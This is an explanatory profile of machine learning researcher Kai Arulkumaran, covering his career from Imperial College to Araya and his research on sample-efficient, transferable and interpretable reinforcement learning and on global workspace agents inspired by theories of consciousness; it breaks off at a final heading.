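# Kai Arulkumaran: career and research from Imperial College London to Araya in Tokyo

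## Who is Kai Arulkumaran, and how did he come to work at Araya?

Kai Arulkumaran is a machine learning researcher who works mainly on reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize its reward over time. He studied at Cambridge and Imperial College London, received his PhD from Imperial in 2020 under Anil Bharath, and went on to work at Araya, a Tokyo company founded by the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai. At Araya he has led a team working on robots that people control with brain signals, and he has written about consciousness and AI with Kanai and Arthur Juliani.

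### From Cambridge to a doctorate at Imperial

Arulkumaran gave the fullest account of his education in his author's note to Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues' *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which lists a BA in computer science from Cambridge in 2012 and an MSc in biomedical engineering from Imperial in 2014. In DiscoverPhDs' *Kai Arulkumaran*, an interview from the fourth year of his doctorate, he recalled that he had never planned to do a PhD. He went back to university after his first employer laid him off, and there he realised how much he liked being somewhere he could always learn more. He named neither the employer nor the year. The layoff most likely happened between the two degrees, but that is a guess from the dates.

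Imperial's Department of Bioengineering funded Arulkumaran's PhD. Its start date is undocumented, though he was publishing with Bharath by 2016. His thesis, *Sample efficiency, transfer learning and interpretability for deep reinforcement learning*, is dated January 2020, and Imperial awarded the degree that June.

Bharath was a Reader in the department, a British academic rank just below professor. He had trained in electronic engineering and signal processing, had co-founded the company Cortexica Vision Systems, and was interested in neural networks that interpret images. His group, the BICI Lab, is small and has wide interests. Imperial College London's *People*, an undated membership page, lists eight current doctoral students, half of whom have a primary supervisor elsewhere, and six recent doctoral alumni, including Arulkumaran. The group's collaborators come from organisations including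 DeepMind, Hammersmith Hospital and the Royal College of Music.

According to Imperial College London's *Reinforcement Learning*, the lab works on making particular algorithms learn from less data, finding tools to inspect trained networks, and building unusual test problems, such as tracing nerve fibres through microscope images. Arulkumaran worked on the first two with a fellow student, Tianhong Dai.

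He told DiscoverPhDs that he had picked the lab because he got on well with his supervisor, who was "very supportive and gives me a lot of freedom". A student is not a neutral judge of a current supervisor, but his publications also suggest he had freedom. The reading list in the notes to his TalkRL podcast interview, *Kai Arulkumaran on AlphaStar and Evolutionary Computation, Domain Randomisation, Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, includes a 2016 paper with Marta Garnelo and Murray Shanahan, and a paper with Antoine Cully and Julian Togelius on a StarCraft-playing system. Bharath is not an author of either. The list also links to Arulkumaran's public code for agents that play Atari games. He told DiscoverPhDs that work on open-source research software was among the best parts of his PhD.

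### The field he works in: a robot reaching for a cup

When a robot arm uses a camera to reach for a cup on a table, the program that moves the arm is the *agent*. At every time step, it receives an observation (the camera image and perhaps the joint angles) and picks an action, a small movement. It then gets a new observation and a number, the *reward*. The simplest reward is 1 when the gripper touches the cup, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. The agent's *policy*, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes.

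The agent's target is the sum of rewards over a whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less. Arulkumaran and colleagues write this sum, the return, as

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an arm that touches the cup on the tenth step earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. One that dithers until the twentieth earns about 0.14. An agent that maximises the expected return will therefore learn to be quick, although nobody wrote "be quick" into the program.

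This is hard because nobody tells the arm which movements were good. If it moves at random and bumps the cup on step 40, it is unclear which of the 40 movements helped. A common remedy is to also learn a *value function*, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a given situation. A movement that takes the arm from a poor situation to a promising one then counts as good, even if the attempt ends before the gripper reaches the cup.

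A camera image consists of many thousands of numbers, so no table could list the right movement for every possible image. A *neural network*, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, can replace the table. Training gradually changes the weights to improve the network's outputs. Here the network takes in the image and outputs a probability for each movement. *Deep reinforcement learning* is RL in which neural networks represent the agent's policy, its value estimates or both.

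In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images. They note that the end of the arm can also block the camera's view of the object. A network that reacts only to the current image then has no view of the object. A *recurrent network* carries an internal state from one time step to the next, so it can retain where the object was a moment ago.

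Trial and error also takes a lot of experience, and a real robot arm is slow and can break. Researchers therefore often train in a simulator and transfer the result to the real robot, though the simulator may not match reality. A method's *sample efficiency* is how little experience it needs to reach a given performance, and it is one of the three subjects of Arulkumaran's thesis.

*Imitation learning* avoids the trial and error. A person steers the arm to the cup many times while a computer records the camera images and the person's movements. The network then learns to reproduce the person's movement for each image, which is ordinary supervised learning with the human's choices as the correct answers. This plain form, called behavioural cloning, needs no reward. However, the policy has examples only of situations the person happened to get into, so it may fail if the arm drifts into a different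 one.

### Internships and a stay at NNAISENSE

In his 2017 author's note, Arulkumaran listed himself as a research intern that year at Microsoft Research and at Magic Pony, a London machine learning start-up that Twitter had bought in 2016. The note does not specify which Microsoft office he worked in. The Microsoft internship is consistent with a 2018 paper in the TalkRL notes, which he co-wrote with Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research, on learning models of partly hidden environments from little data.

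A later biography, longer but less detailed, appears in RIKEN AIP's *Towards Brain-Controlled Robots* (2024), the announcement of a talk he gave at the Japanese AI research centre. It lists "work experience" at DeepMind, FAIR (Facebook's AI laboratory), Microsoft Research, Twitter Cortex and NNAISENSE. Cortex was Twitter's machine learning group, which took in the Magic Pony team, so that entry probably refers to the 2017 internship. The announcement gives no dates, job titles or locations for DeepMind and FAIR, so it doesn't establish that he was an intern at either.

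Arulkumaran's time at NNAISENSE, a company in Lugano, Switzerland, is better documented. He wrote a paper with Dylan Ashley, Rupesh Srivastava and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the last two of whom were affiliated with the company, and he states in a footnote that he did part of the work while at NNAISENSE. He doesn't say when he was there, but the paper's method goes back to reports that Schmidhuber and Srivastava released in 2019, so it was plausibly around the end of his PhD or soon after.

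*All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues, 2022) joins the two ways of teaching the arm. It develops "upside down" RL, in which the agent is given a return to achieve and a time limit, instead of trying to maximise its return as a conventional agent does. It learns which action goes with that command by supervised learning. For the cup, the command might be "collect a return of 1 within 50 steps". The training data are recorded attempts, including failures, which serve as examples of how to collect a return of 0. If the command is left empty, the method reduces to behavioural cloning.

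The researchers tested one network design, with the same settings throughout, on five versions of CartPole, a classic exercise where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step, up to 500. In the imitation version, the agent learned from five perfect episodes. In another, it had only an earlier agent's 1,000 worst attempts, which averaged 162 points. It learned in all five versions. But CartPole is among the easiest control problems, and the researchers acknowledge that specialised algorithms may do better and ask whether the idea can scale.

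### Araya, Ryota Kanai and the Moonshot programme

The same paper, from February 2022, lists Arulkumaran's affiliations as Araya and Imperial. He had joined the company by then, sometime after finishing his thesis, but the month and how he was hired are undocumented. In the student interview, he had been undecided between a big company, a start-up and academia. Araya was in some ways an obvious fit, since he had studied AI in a bioengineering department and said he took a little inspiration from neuroscience.

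Araya's founder, Ryota Kanai, came from neuroscience. According to GESDA's *Ryota Kanai* (2025), he graduated from Kyoto University in 2000 and received a PhD from Utrecht in 2005 for work on how people process visual information. He then did research at the California Institute of Technology and University College London and became a Reader in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Sussex. He has worked at Araya full time since 2015. The company seems to be a little older, since Zawya's *ARAYA INC*, a business directory entry that relies on Crunchbase data, gives 2013 as the founding year.

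Araya makes its money from applied AI. The directory entry describes systems that recognise people, objects and states from images and sensors, and a technique for compressing neural networks so that they run faster and use less power. Kanai has also directed a publicly funded research project there to build artificial systems with conscious experience, intention and will, according to *Construction of artificial consciousness and its application in real life situations*, from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder. That interest is the background to the papers on consciousness, and Juliani came into the work through Araya too. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) compares three theories of what consciousness does. At the time, Juliani held posts at both Microsoft Research in New York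 and Araya, and the other authors, Arulkumaran, Shuntaro Sasai and Kanai, were all at Araya.

The robot research is funded separately, through Japan's Moonshot programme, which supports long-range research towards ten national goals. JST administers seven of these, according to its *Moonshot R&D Program Overview* (2025). Goal 1 is a society in which, by 2050, people are free from the limits of body, brain, space and time. JST selected a project by Kanai under that goal in 2020, the year of Arulkumaran's doctorate. JST's *Liberation from Biological Limitations via Physical, Cognitive and Perceptual Augmentation* describes the plan for a "cybernetic avatar", such as a robot that acts for a person at a distance. AI would estimate the user's intentions from brain activity and other signals, so that the user could operate the avatar at will.

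Kanai manages the project from a post at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International, and his own company is one of the participants. Other participants come from Keio, Waseda, the University of Tokyo and Sony's computer science laboratory. According to JST's *Development of IoB Interfaces* (2023), the goal of one strand, the "Internet of Brains", is to read thoughts and mental states in everyday surroundings with devices as ordinary as headphones fitted with EEG sensors. These sensors pick up the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull.

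### His post at Araya

Arulkumaran had a leading role in this project early on. Kanai's progress report for April 2021 to March 2022, *身体的能力と知覚能力の拡張による身体の制約からの解放* (roughly, "freedom from the body's constraints by extending physical and perceptual abilities"), lists him and Sasai among the people responsible for the project's research tasks, both as team leaders in Araya's research office. Arulkumaran was therefore leading a team by March 2022, but the report does not specify which team either of them led, so his may not yet have been the reinforcement learning team.

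That team appears by name in the RIKEN AIP announcement of August 2024, where Arulkumaran's title is Research Team Lead. In the abstract, he described the team's mission as research on general-purpose "embodied" AI (AI that acts through a body) to develop future brain-robot interfaces (BRIs). These systems turn measured brain activity into commands for a robot. He listed the team's areas of work as manipulation skills, planning, scene understanding and collaboration.

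This is his latest documented position. He is the last-named author of Zhang, Dossa and colleagues' *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (June 2026), a paper on a robot arm that users direct by gaze and imagined movement, funded by the same Moonshot grant. According to a footnote, all five authors "were with Araya" at the time of the work. The past tense covers the whole group and may be there only because the first author, Shangkai Zhang, gives a University of Tokyo address. Arulkumaran's address is still an Araya one, but whether he was employed there when the paper came out is unconfirmed.

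## What did his doctoral research find?

Arulkumaran's thesis investigated three obstacles to using deep RL for practical tasks such as controlling robots, where it had done much less well than in board and video games. The methods need a lot of experience (sample efficiency), what they learn on one task may not help with the next (transfer), and it is hard to tell why a trained network acts as it does (interpretability). He made some progress on each, mostly in small games and simulators, but one of his ideas about transfer worked poorly once the tasks became more complex. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2019 and used networks that are tiny by current standards.

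### Sample efficiency: looking up past attempts

Deep RL agents typically need hundreds of times more experience than a person to reach a similar level, as Sarrico, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) noted in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy Mellowmax Episodic Control*. One reason is that neural networks learn in small steps. If a robot arm touches a cup once by luck, training changes the network's weights only slightly, so the arm may need many more lucky touches before its behaviour changes.

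*Episodic control* gets around this by storing the attempts themselves. The name comes from episodic memory, a person's memory of particular events. The simplest version, model-free episodic control, works like this:

1. For each possible action, the agent keeps a table of situations in which it took that action, along with the return that followed.
2. In a new situation, it finds the most similar entries in each table and averages their returns. That average is its estimate of the action's value.
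3. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random in case there is something better to find.
4. When the attempt ends, it adds the new situations and returns to the tables. If an entry already exists, it keeps the higher return.

Suppose the three nearest entries in the "move left" table have returns of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their plain average is 0.6. Sarrico and colleagues weighted closer entries more heavily, by roughly one divided by the squared distance. If the 0.9 entry is at distance 1 and the others are at distance 2, the weights are 1, ¼ and ¼, so the estimate is (0.9 + 0.15 + 0.075) / 1.5 = 0.75. If the estimate for "move right" is 0.5, the arm goes left. One good attempt can therefore change what the arm does the next time it is in a similar position.

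Camera images contain too many numbers to compare directly, so the agent first compresses them. The model-free version can do this with a fixed random formula. A later version, neural episodic control, trains a network to compress the images in a way that reflects which ones are similar for the purposes of the task. In 2019, Arulkumaran wrote two papers with Andrea Agostinelli, Marta Sarrico, Pierre Richemond and Bharath that tested changes to both versions.

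One paper was about the size of the tables, which take up memory and which the agent has to search at every step. When a table is full, the standard rule is to overwrite the entry that has gone unused the longest. In *Memory-Efficient Episodic Control Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Online k-means*, Agostinelli, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) tried merging similar entries into clusters instead. If a cluster stands for n past situations and has value Q, a new situation with return R changes its value to

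(nQ + R) / (n + 1)

and shifts the cluster's position in the same way. With n = 4, Q = 0.5 and R = 1, the value becomes 0.6. But this ordinary form of online k-means has a drawback: once n reaches 1,000, new experience hardly moves the cluster at all. The researchers' "dynamic" version therefore also subtracts 1/N from every cluster's count after each merge, where N is the number of clusters. Each merge adds one to a single count and removes one in total across all of them. Clusters that the agent no longer meets shrink to zero, and new situations take their place.

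Dynamic clustering helped most when memory was scarce. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, neural episodic control that could store 50 entries per action averaged 326 points with dynamic clustering and 161 with the standard rule. When it could store 10,000 entries, the standard rule did better, averaging 309 points to dynamic clustering's 265. On Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, dynamic clustering had the best score in 10 of 12 settings.

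The Atari results were less consistent. In Ms. Pac-Man, clustering raised the model-free version's average score from 2,660 to 4,143 with 10,000 entries per action, but lowered it from 5,245 to 2,862 with 100,000. In Q\*bert, with the larger tables, clustering cut the score from 4,930 to 1,140. The old rule is therefore probably the better choice when the larger table is practical. Agostinelli and colleagues suggest that merging may make it harder to tell apart screens that differ by only a few pixels.

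### Choosing what to try next

The other 2019 paper was about the random choices in step 3. These can waste experience, because a hopeless action is as likely as a promising one. An alternative is to pick each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its estimated value and β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) found a way to set β separately in every situation. They start from the *mellowmax* of the n action values:

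mm(Q) = (1/ω) · log[ (e^(ωQ₁) + e^(ωQ₂) + … + e^(ωQₙ)) / n ]

The mellowmax is close to the average of the values when ω is near 0 and close to their maximum when ω is large. The agent then uses the β that makes the expected value of its random choice equal to the mellowmax. This gives the *maximum entropy mellowmax policy*, so called because its probabilities are the most evenly spread of any with that expected value.

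The agent experiments more when the actions are closer in value. For example, if ω = 5 and two actions are worth 1 and 0, their mellowmax is 0.86, so the agent picks the better action 86% of the time. If the actions are worth 0.1 and 0, the mellowmax is 0.056, and it picks the better one 56% of the time.

Asadi and Littman proved that one standard learning method settles on a single answer under this policy. Sarrico and colleagues used the policy only for exploration, within episodic control, so the guarantee may not carry over. They tested the policy on CartPole, Acrobot, two small mazes and five Atari games. Every method solved CartPole, and on Acrobot mellowmax learned sooner and reached a higher final score than the others. The neural version did poorly in the mazes with nearly every exploration method. The table gives the model-free version's average final Atari scores over three runs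 of 5 million steps, with a conventional deep RL agent for comparison.

| Game | Episodic control, occasional random action | Episodic control, mellowmax | Conventional deep RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 62 | 68 | 26 |
| Q\*bert | 3,896 | 11,610 | 3,743 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,178 | 6,968 | 2,101 |
| Space Invaders | 672 | 1,029 | 737 |
| Pong | 17 | 7 | 6 |

Mellowmax nearly tripled the Q\*bert score but lowered the Pong score. The neural version also improved in Q\*bert, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, but failed at Bowling and Pong with either kind of exploration.

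A bigger weakness is that ω needs tuning. Sarrico and colleagues tried values from 10 to 60 for each game and reported results for the best one. The 5 million steps don't include the experience used in that search, which matters because the method is meant to save experience. They acknowledged that such searches are prohibitive in Atari and left automatic tuning for future work.

Arulkumaran, Hofmann and colleagues took a different approach to the same problem in *Variational Inference for Data-Efficient Model Learning in POMDPs* (Tschiatschek et al., 2018). They combined deep learning with variational inference, a way of approximating hidden quantities, so that an agent could learn a model with few assumptions about the task and then work out a policy from it. After the thesis, Arulkumaran and Dai worked on making an agent's action sequences and practice goals more varied, according to Imperial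 College London's page, which mentions a 2021 conference paper.

Researchers are still working on sample efficiency, and on episodic control in particular. In a chapter on episodic control in the Leiden doctoral thesis *Enhancing autonomy and efficiency in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*, Yang (2025) concludes that stitching together remembered successes is preferable to RL when a task is deterministic and needs a quick solution. Yang recommends switching between the two methods.

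Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that methods which reward random behaviour during training can fail at control tasks that need precise actions. Sarrico and colleagues did not train their agents that way, so the finding doesn't directly count against their method, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying Atari results to a robot arm.

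### Transfer: one network with several heads

Learning one task can help with another (*positive transfer*) or interfere with it (*negative transfer*). Arulkumaran, Dilokthanakul and colleagues (2016) studied both in *Classifying Options for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple game called Catch. A ball one pixel wide falls down a 24-by-24 screen, and the agent moves a paddle to meet it. The balls are white in one episode and grey in the next. In the positive transfer version, catching either colour earns 1 point. In the negative transfer version, catching a grey ball earns 1 point and catching a white one loses 1, so the agent has to catch grey balls and avoid white ones, although they look much alike.

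The standard agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the screen as input and estimates the return for each action. The researchers split the top of this network into two "heads", one per colour, above shared layers that process the image. During training, a program with access to the right answer selected which head the agent used. A second, supervisory network learned to make that choice from the screen and took over during testing.

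To make the comparison fair, they gave each head half as many units as the standard network's top layer. They also tested an ordinary network with a half-size top layer, in case a smaller network was easier to train. Over 15 runs, the two-headed network learned the negative version much faster than the standard one. The half-size network could reach the same score but needed more experience, so the split itself seems to have helped. The design made little difference in the positive version.

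The method needs a person to divide the task into parts beforehand. In the thesis, Arulkumaran also tried separate heads on a harder problem, *continual learning*, in which an agent learns tasks one after another. Networks trained this way are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, where learning a new task ruins their performance on earlier ones. Separate heads worked well in a simple environment but were of limited use in a more complex one, and he concluded that the strategy does not scale well.

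A plausible explanation is that the heads protect only the top of the network. If a new task changes the shared layers, an old head receives different inputs from those it was trained on. The 2016 paper had already mentioned that tasks could interfere in the lower layers. Forgetting remains a problem for RL. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, lists it first among the obstacles that continual learners need to overcome.

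*Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) takes a different approach to transfer by changing what the agent learns about. A neural network turns the screen into a list of objects with their types and positions, and the system then learns a separate table of action values for each pair of object types. In the test game, the agent gains a point for touching a cross and loses one for touching a circle. What it learns about a cross just to its right applies anywhere on the screen.

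When crosses and circles appeared at random positions, about 70% of the objects the trained symbolic agent touched were crosses. A DQN was still at around 50%, no better than chance, after 1,000 rounds of training. When the layout was always the same, the DQN reached 100%, while the symbolic agent stayed at about 70%. When both trained on the fixed layout and were tested on random ones, the symbolic agent again reached about 70% and the DQN was at chance.

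The symbolic agent coped better with change, but it was worse at a game that the DQN could effectively memorize. The game was also easy to turn into symbols because it had only three simple shapes on a plain background. Arulkumaran contributed the comparison with the DQN, which he and Garnelo ran with his open-source Atari code. His co-authors developed the system's ideas and algorithms.

### Interpretability: what training on random colours does to a robot's network

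The symbolic agent's choices are fairly easy to explain because a person can look up the values behind each one, which isn't possible with a camera-driven neural network. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, with the first two contributing equally, examined networks of this kind trained with *domain randomisation*, a common way to prepare a simulated robot for the real world. This method keeps changing how the simulation looks, in the hope that the real world will look like just another variation.

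They trained agents to reach a red ball with one of two simulated arms, Fetch or Jaco. Some agents trained with fixed visuals. For the others, the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at every step. Some agents also received readings from the arm's joints. The researchers trained five agents for each of the eight combinations of arm, visuals and joint readings, then tested them on changes that were not part of the training. The table gives success rates for the Jaco agents with joint readings, all of which succeeded more than 99% of the time in the normal scene.

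| Change to the scene | Trained on fixed visuals | Trained on random visuals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yellow ball | 45% | 99% |
| Extra red cube | 26% | 97% |
| Noisy image | 48% | 90% |
| Reflective ground | 62% | 95% |
| Dim light | 59% | 44% |
| Camera moved by 20 cm | 40% | 36% |

For this arm, randomised training helped a great deal with extra objects, but not with dim light or a moved camera. The camera failure is unsurprising because training had never included a moved camera. More surprisingly, Jaco agents without joint readings did almost perfectly on the random visuals but succeeded only 65% of the time in the simulator's plain default scene, apparently because they had overfitted to the randomness.

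To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers recorded internal activity under each test condition and measured its *entanglement*, or how far activity from different conditions mixed together instead of forming separate clusters. More mixing is desirable here because it suggests that the network responds in much the same way whether or not, for example, the ground is reflective. Randomised training raised the score in every layer they measured. In the recurrent layer of the Jaco agents, it rose from 0.66 to 1.37 with joint readings, but only from 0.68 to 0.73 without them.

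They also tested whether the agents used their memory, by holding the recurrent layer's internal state at its average value. For Fetch agents without joint readings, this cut the success rate from 98% to 66% after randomised training, but only from 100% to 99% after training on fixed visuals. The other combinations showed the same pattern. This is likely because any one image is less reliable when the colours keep changing, so combining several helps.

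The study also gives reasons to distrust interpretability tools used alone. A *saliency map*, which can be made by covering one patch of an image at a time, shows which parts of the image affect the network's output. For two kinds of Jaco agent trained on fixed visuals, the maps showed strong sensitivity to the extra red cube in one and hardly any in the other. Yet the success rates of both fell by more than 70 percentage points when the cube was there. In another agent, removing a unit that looked almost inactive cut the success rate from 81% to 72%.

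Dai and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods together and checking them against performance. That seems right, but they tested only in simulation, on a simple reaching task. They didn't establish how well those tests would predict failures on a real robot, or how well the methods work on today's much larger networks.

### The survey, AlphaStar and open-source code

In 2017, Arulkumaran, Marc Deisenroth, Miles Brundage and Bharath published a 13-page survey in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*. It introduced RL, explained the main ways of combining it with neural networks, and covered current research topics such as imitation learning and transfer from simulation to real robots. The survey reported no new experiments, but it gave engineers in neighbouring fields a short introduction to a fast-growing subject.

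Another short paper interpreted someone else's system. AlphaStar, which DeepMind revealed in January 2019, was the first AI system to beat a professional player at the strategy game StarCraft II. Most accounts of it concentrated on deep learning and RL. In *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective*, Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) pointed out that it also trained a whole population of agents, and they connected this to three ideas from evolutionary computing:

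- **Lamarckian evolution:** a weaker agent receives a copy of a stronger one's trained network, so it inherits what the other learned during its "lifetime". It also gets a slightly altered copy of the stronger agent's training settings.
- **Co-evolution:** the agents train against one another, so their opponents improve as they do.
- **Quality diversity:** some agents have extra goals, such as beating a particular opponent or building more of a certain unit, which keeps a variety of strategies in the population. This is useful in StarCraft, where no single strategy is best.

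Arulkumaran also published code for others to use. Besides the Atari agents, the TalkRL notes link to *rlenvs*, a collection of RL environments, and *Rainbow*, his implementation of a method developed by other researchers. The method adds six improvements to the DQN, including a better way of choosing which past experiences to learn from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lecture slides from his time at Imperial, he presented it as the state of the art for anyone with a single graphics processor and pointed students to his code.

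## What do his papers with Juliani and Kanai say about consciousness and AI?

Arulkumaran has written two papers on consciousness with Juliani, Kanai and their Araya colleague Shuntaro Sasai. In the first, from 2022, they argue that the main functions of consciousness are what make a mind generally intelligent, so AI researchers have a practical reason to imitate them. In the second, from 2024, they tested part of this idea on a simulated agent that searches buildings for the source of a sound. It clearly did better than a more conventional agent only when both had little memory. They don't claim in either paper that an AI system has experiences.

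### What consciousness does and how it feels

The philosopher Ned Block separated two meanings of "consciousness" in 1995. *Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, such as how coffee tastes to the person drinking it. A person has *access consciousness* of information if they can report it, reason with it and act on it. Juliani and colleagues restrict their argument to access consciousness. They examine conscious function, meaning what consciousness does for thought and behaviour, and leave aside why it feels like anything.

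They justify this with David Chalmers's thought experiment about philosophical zombies, beings that act exactly as people do but feel nothing. Such beings are at least imaginable, but it is much harder to imagine a being that acts like a person without being able to access information or keep it in mind. They therefore reason that if consciousness is linked to intelligence, the link must be through access.

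They follow the AI researcher François Chollet in defining intelligence as the speed at which an agent acquires new skills, divided by the experience, prior knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so. This is close to sample efficiency. If two robot arms start with the same prior knowledge and built-in structure, and learn to pick up a cup equally well, one in 100 attempts and the other in 10,000, the first counts as more intelligent.

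### Three theories of conscious function

Suppose someone is reading when a phone in another room rings briefly and stops. Each of the three theories in the 2022 paper explains a different part of what happens next.

According to *global workspace theory* (GWT), the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and has one shared store with limited capacity. The ringing becomes conscious when it enters this store, which broadcasts it to the other processes. The reader can then mention the phone, remember who was due to call, or get up. In the theory, selective attention controls what enters the store, and working memory keeps it there. Juliani and colleagues match these abilities to the attention mechanism in transformers (the networks behind today's language models), to networks that combine several senses, and to networks built from separate modules.

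Kanai and others proposed *information generation theory* in 2019. On this view, people are conscious of the output of an internal model of the world, not of the raw signals from their senses. The senses usually guide the model, but it can also run without them, as when people dream or picture something out of sight. One piece of evidence comes from a person with brain damage who could not report seeing a slot but could still post a letter through it. The person failed if the slot disappeared from view before they moved, apparently because they had no lasting internal picture of it. The theory links consciousness to the ability to simulate events that are not happening. In AI, the closest methods are generative models and model-based RL, where an agent learns to predict the results of its actions.

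According to *attention schema theory*, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and people are aware of what is in this model. For example, someone who is reading when a phone rings knows both that it rang and that they are now listening instead of reading, so they can decide to go back to their book. The model helps people adapt their attention to new situations. Juliani and colleagues connect the theory with meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn the next one faster. They concede that the theory does not specify a clear mechanism.

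They conclude that all three theories tie consciousness to general intelligence. Some connection was guaranteed, because access consciousness is by definition information available for reasoning. The choice of theories also matters, because the paper sets aside integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system is organised, whatever the system does. The claim that the three functions depend on one another is more substantial.

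### Mental time travel

To show this, Juliani and colleagues use *mental time travel*, the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for projecting oneself into a past or future event and taking part in it. They distinguish four levels of ability:

- **Direct experience:** the agent learns only from what is happening to it now. The simplest RL methods work this way.
- **Replay:** it can also learn from stored experiences. Episodic control, which Arulkumaran studied for his doctorate, is at this level.
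- **Preplay:** it can simulate possible futures, but only in a familiar environment and for its present goal. Rats seem to do this when they pause at a junction in a maze, and so do some model-based RL agents.
- **Mental time travel:** it can imagine environments it has never visited and goals it does not yet have, as people did when they imagined flying to the moon.

The last level needs all three functions. An internal model has to generate a coherent series of events, and a workspace has to hold the relevant parts and keep the present from interfering. The traveller also needs a model of their own attention to know that the events are imagined. In the proposed design, the internal model therefore feeds the workspace, and an attention schema monitors and adjusts what the workspace selects.

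Juliani and colleagues also predict how agents with only two of the three components would behave. An agent with an internal model and a workspace should be good at preplay but inflexible about future needs. One with a workspace and an attention schema should adapt quickly, but would need far more experience than an agent with all three. They call mental time travel in the real world "a kind of Turing Test for access consciousness". Passing would be strong evidence of access consciousness, but an agent that failed might still have it.

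The 2022 paper has no experiment, so these are predictions. It is also debatable whether only humans can travel mentally in time. In one study, great apes chose a tool up to an hour before they could use it to get a reward. Juliani and colleagues consider this sophisticated preplay and concede that it may be a rudimentary form of mental time travel.

### The 2024 experiment: finding a dripping sink

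In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent embodied in a realistic multimodal environment* (2024), Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues built and tested the workspace part of the design. Their agent moves through 3D scans of real buildings in a simulator called SoundSpaces, which also models how sound travels through the rooms. At the start of each episode, one of 21 types of object, such as a dripping sink or a crackling fireplace, makes a noise somewhere in the building. The agent has to reach the object and stop there. The noise varies in length and may stop before the agent arrives, in which case the agent has to remember what it heard and search by sight.

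At each step the agent receives a small colour image and a two-channel sound recording, then moves forward, turns left, turns right or stops. In between, it does the following:

1. Two separate networks process the image and the sound. Each has its own recurrent memory, and each also receives the contents of the workspace from the previous step. This is the broadcast.
2. An attention mechanism decides how much to take from the image, the sound and the previous workspace contents. A fourth, empty option allows it to ignore all three.
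3. A central recurrent network combines what it has selected into the new contents of the workspace.
4. The policy picks an action from those contents.

In step 2, the mechanism gives each option a score s and converts the scores into shares:

share of option i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄))

If the sound scores 2, the image 1 and the other two options 0, the shares are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. They always add up to 100%, so more attention to one option means less for the rest. The mechanism repeats this three times per step, scoring the options against the image, the sound and the previous workspace contents in turn.

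The design follows a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others, who turned several theories of consciousness into "indicator properties" to look for in AI systems. The baseline agent was as similar as possible but had only the first of the four workspace properties:

| Indicator property | Workspace agent | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules working in parallel | Yes | Yes |
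| Limited workspace with selective attention | Yes | No |
| Broadcast back to the modules | Yes | No |
| Attention that depends on the workspace's current contents | Yes | No |

Both agents learned by behavioural cloning, copying 500,000 recorded steps of a program with access to the route to the target. Dossa and colleagues did not use RL because an earlier RL agent had succeeded only 25% of the time on this task, despite extra information and hand-built parts. Imitation also meant that both agents learned from the same data. The researchers trained each design five times at every memory size, which took more than 8,600 hours of graphics-processor time.

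### What the workspace changed

The workspace agent reached the target about 80% of the time at every memory size except 256 units, where some runs did poorly. Dossa and colleagues suspect those runs were outliers. The baseline succeeded a little over 60% of the time, was less consistent, and became competitive only with larger memories. An agent acting at random never succeeded.

The workspace therefore seems to have helped when memory was scarce. But the baseline lacked both the attention mechanism and the broadcast, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped. The task was also a weak test of memory. The workspace agent did about as well with a small memory as with a large one, and the researchers concluded that the task requires little memory.

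They also examined how the trained agents used attention. With a small workspace, the agents mixed sight and sound and changed the mixture during an episode. With a large one, attention was closer to all-or-nothing and hardly changed after the start. Individual runs developed different patterns but performed similarly. A small workspace seems to force an agent to keep choosing what to attend to, which a large one makes unnecessary.

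On average, the agents attended little to the workspace's previous contents. However, in the networks that process sight and sound, the connections from those contents were stronger than those from the current image or sound, so the agents were probably using the broadcast to carry information forward in time. Connection strength is only a rough guide, and switching off the broadcast in a trained agent would be a more direct test.

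Another result doesn't fit the theory well. The researchers trained small networks to identify the type of target from each agent's memory. These networks were reliable while the noise played, but their accuracy dropped abruptly for both kinds of agent when it stopped. A global workspace is supposed to retain information, but this one apparently lost the target type, the most useful fact in the task. The agents may often have been close enough to the target by then to finish by sight.

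Dossa and colleagues suggest that a harder task might reveal larger benefits. They also consider two other explanations, that a workspace confers only a trivial advantage or that the indicator properties are too vague to capture what the brain's workspace does. They think the second of these is more likely, since evolution has preserved the brain's workspace despite the resources it requires.

### Does a workspace make an agent conscious?

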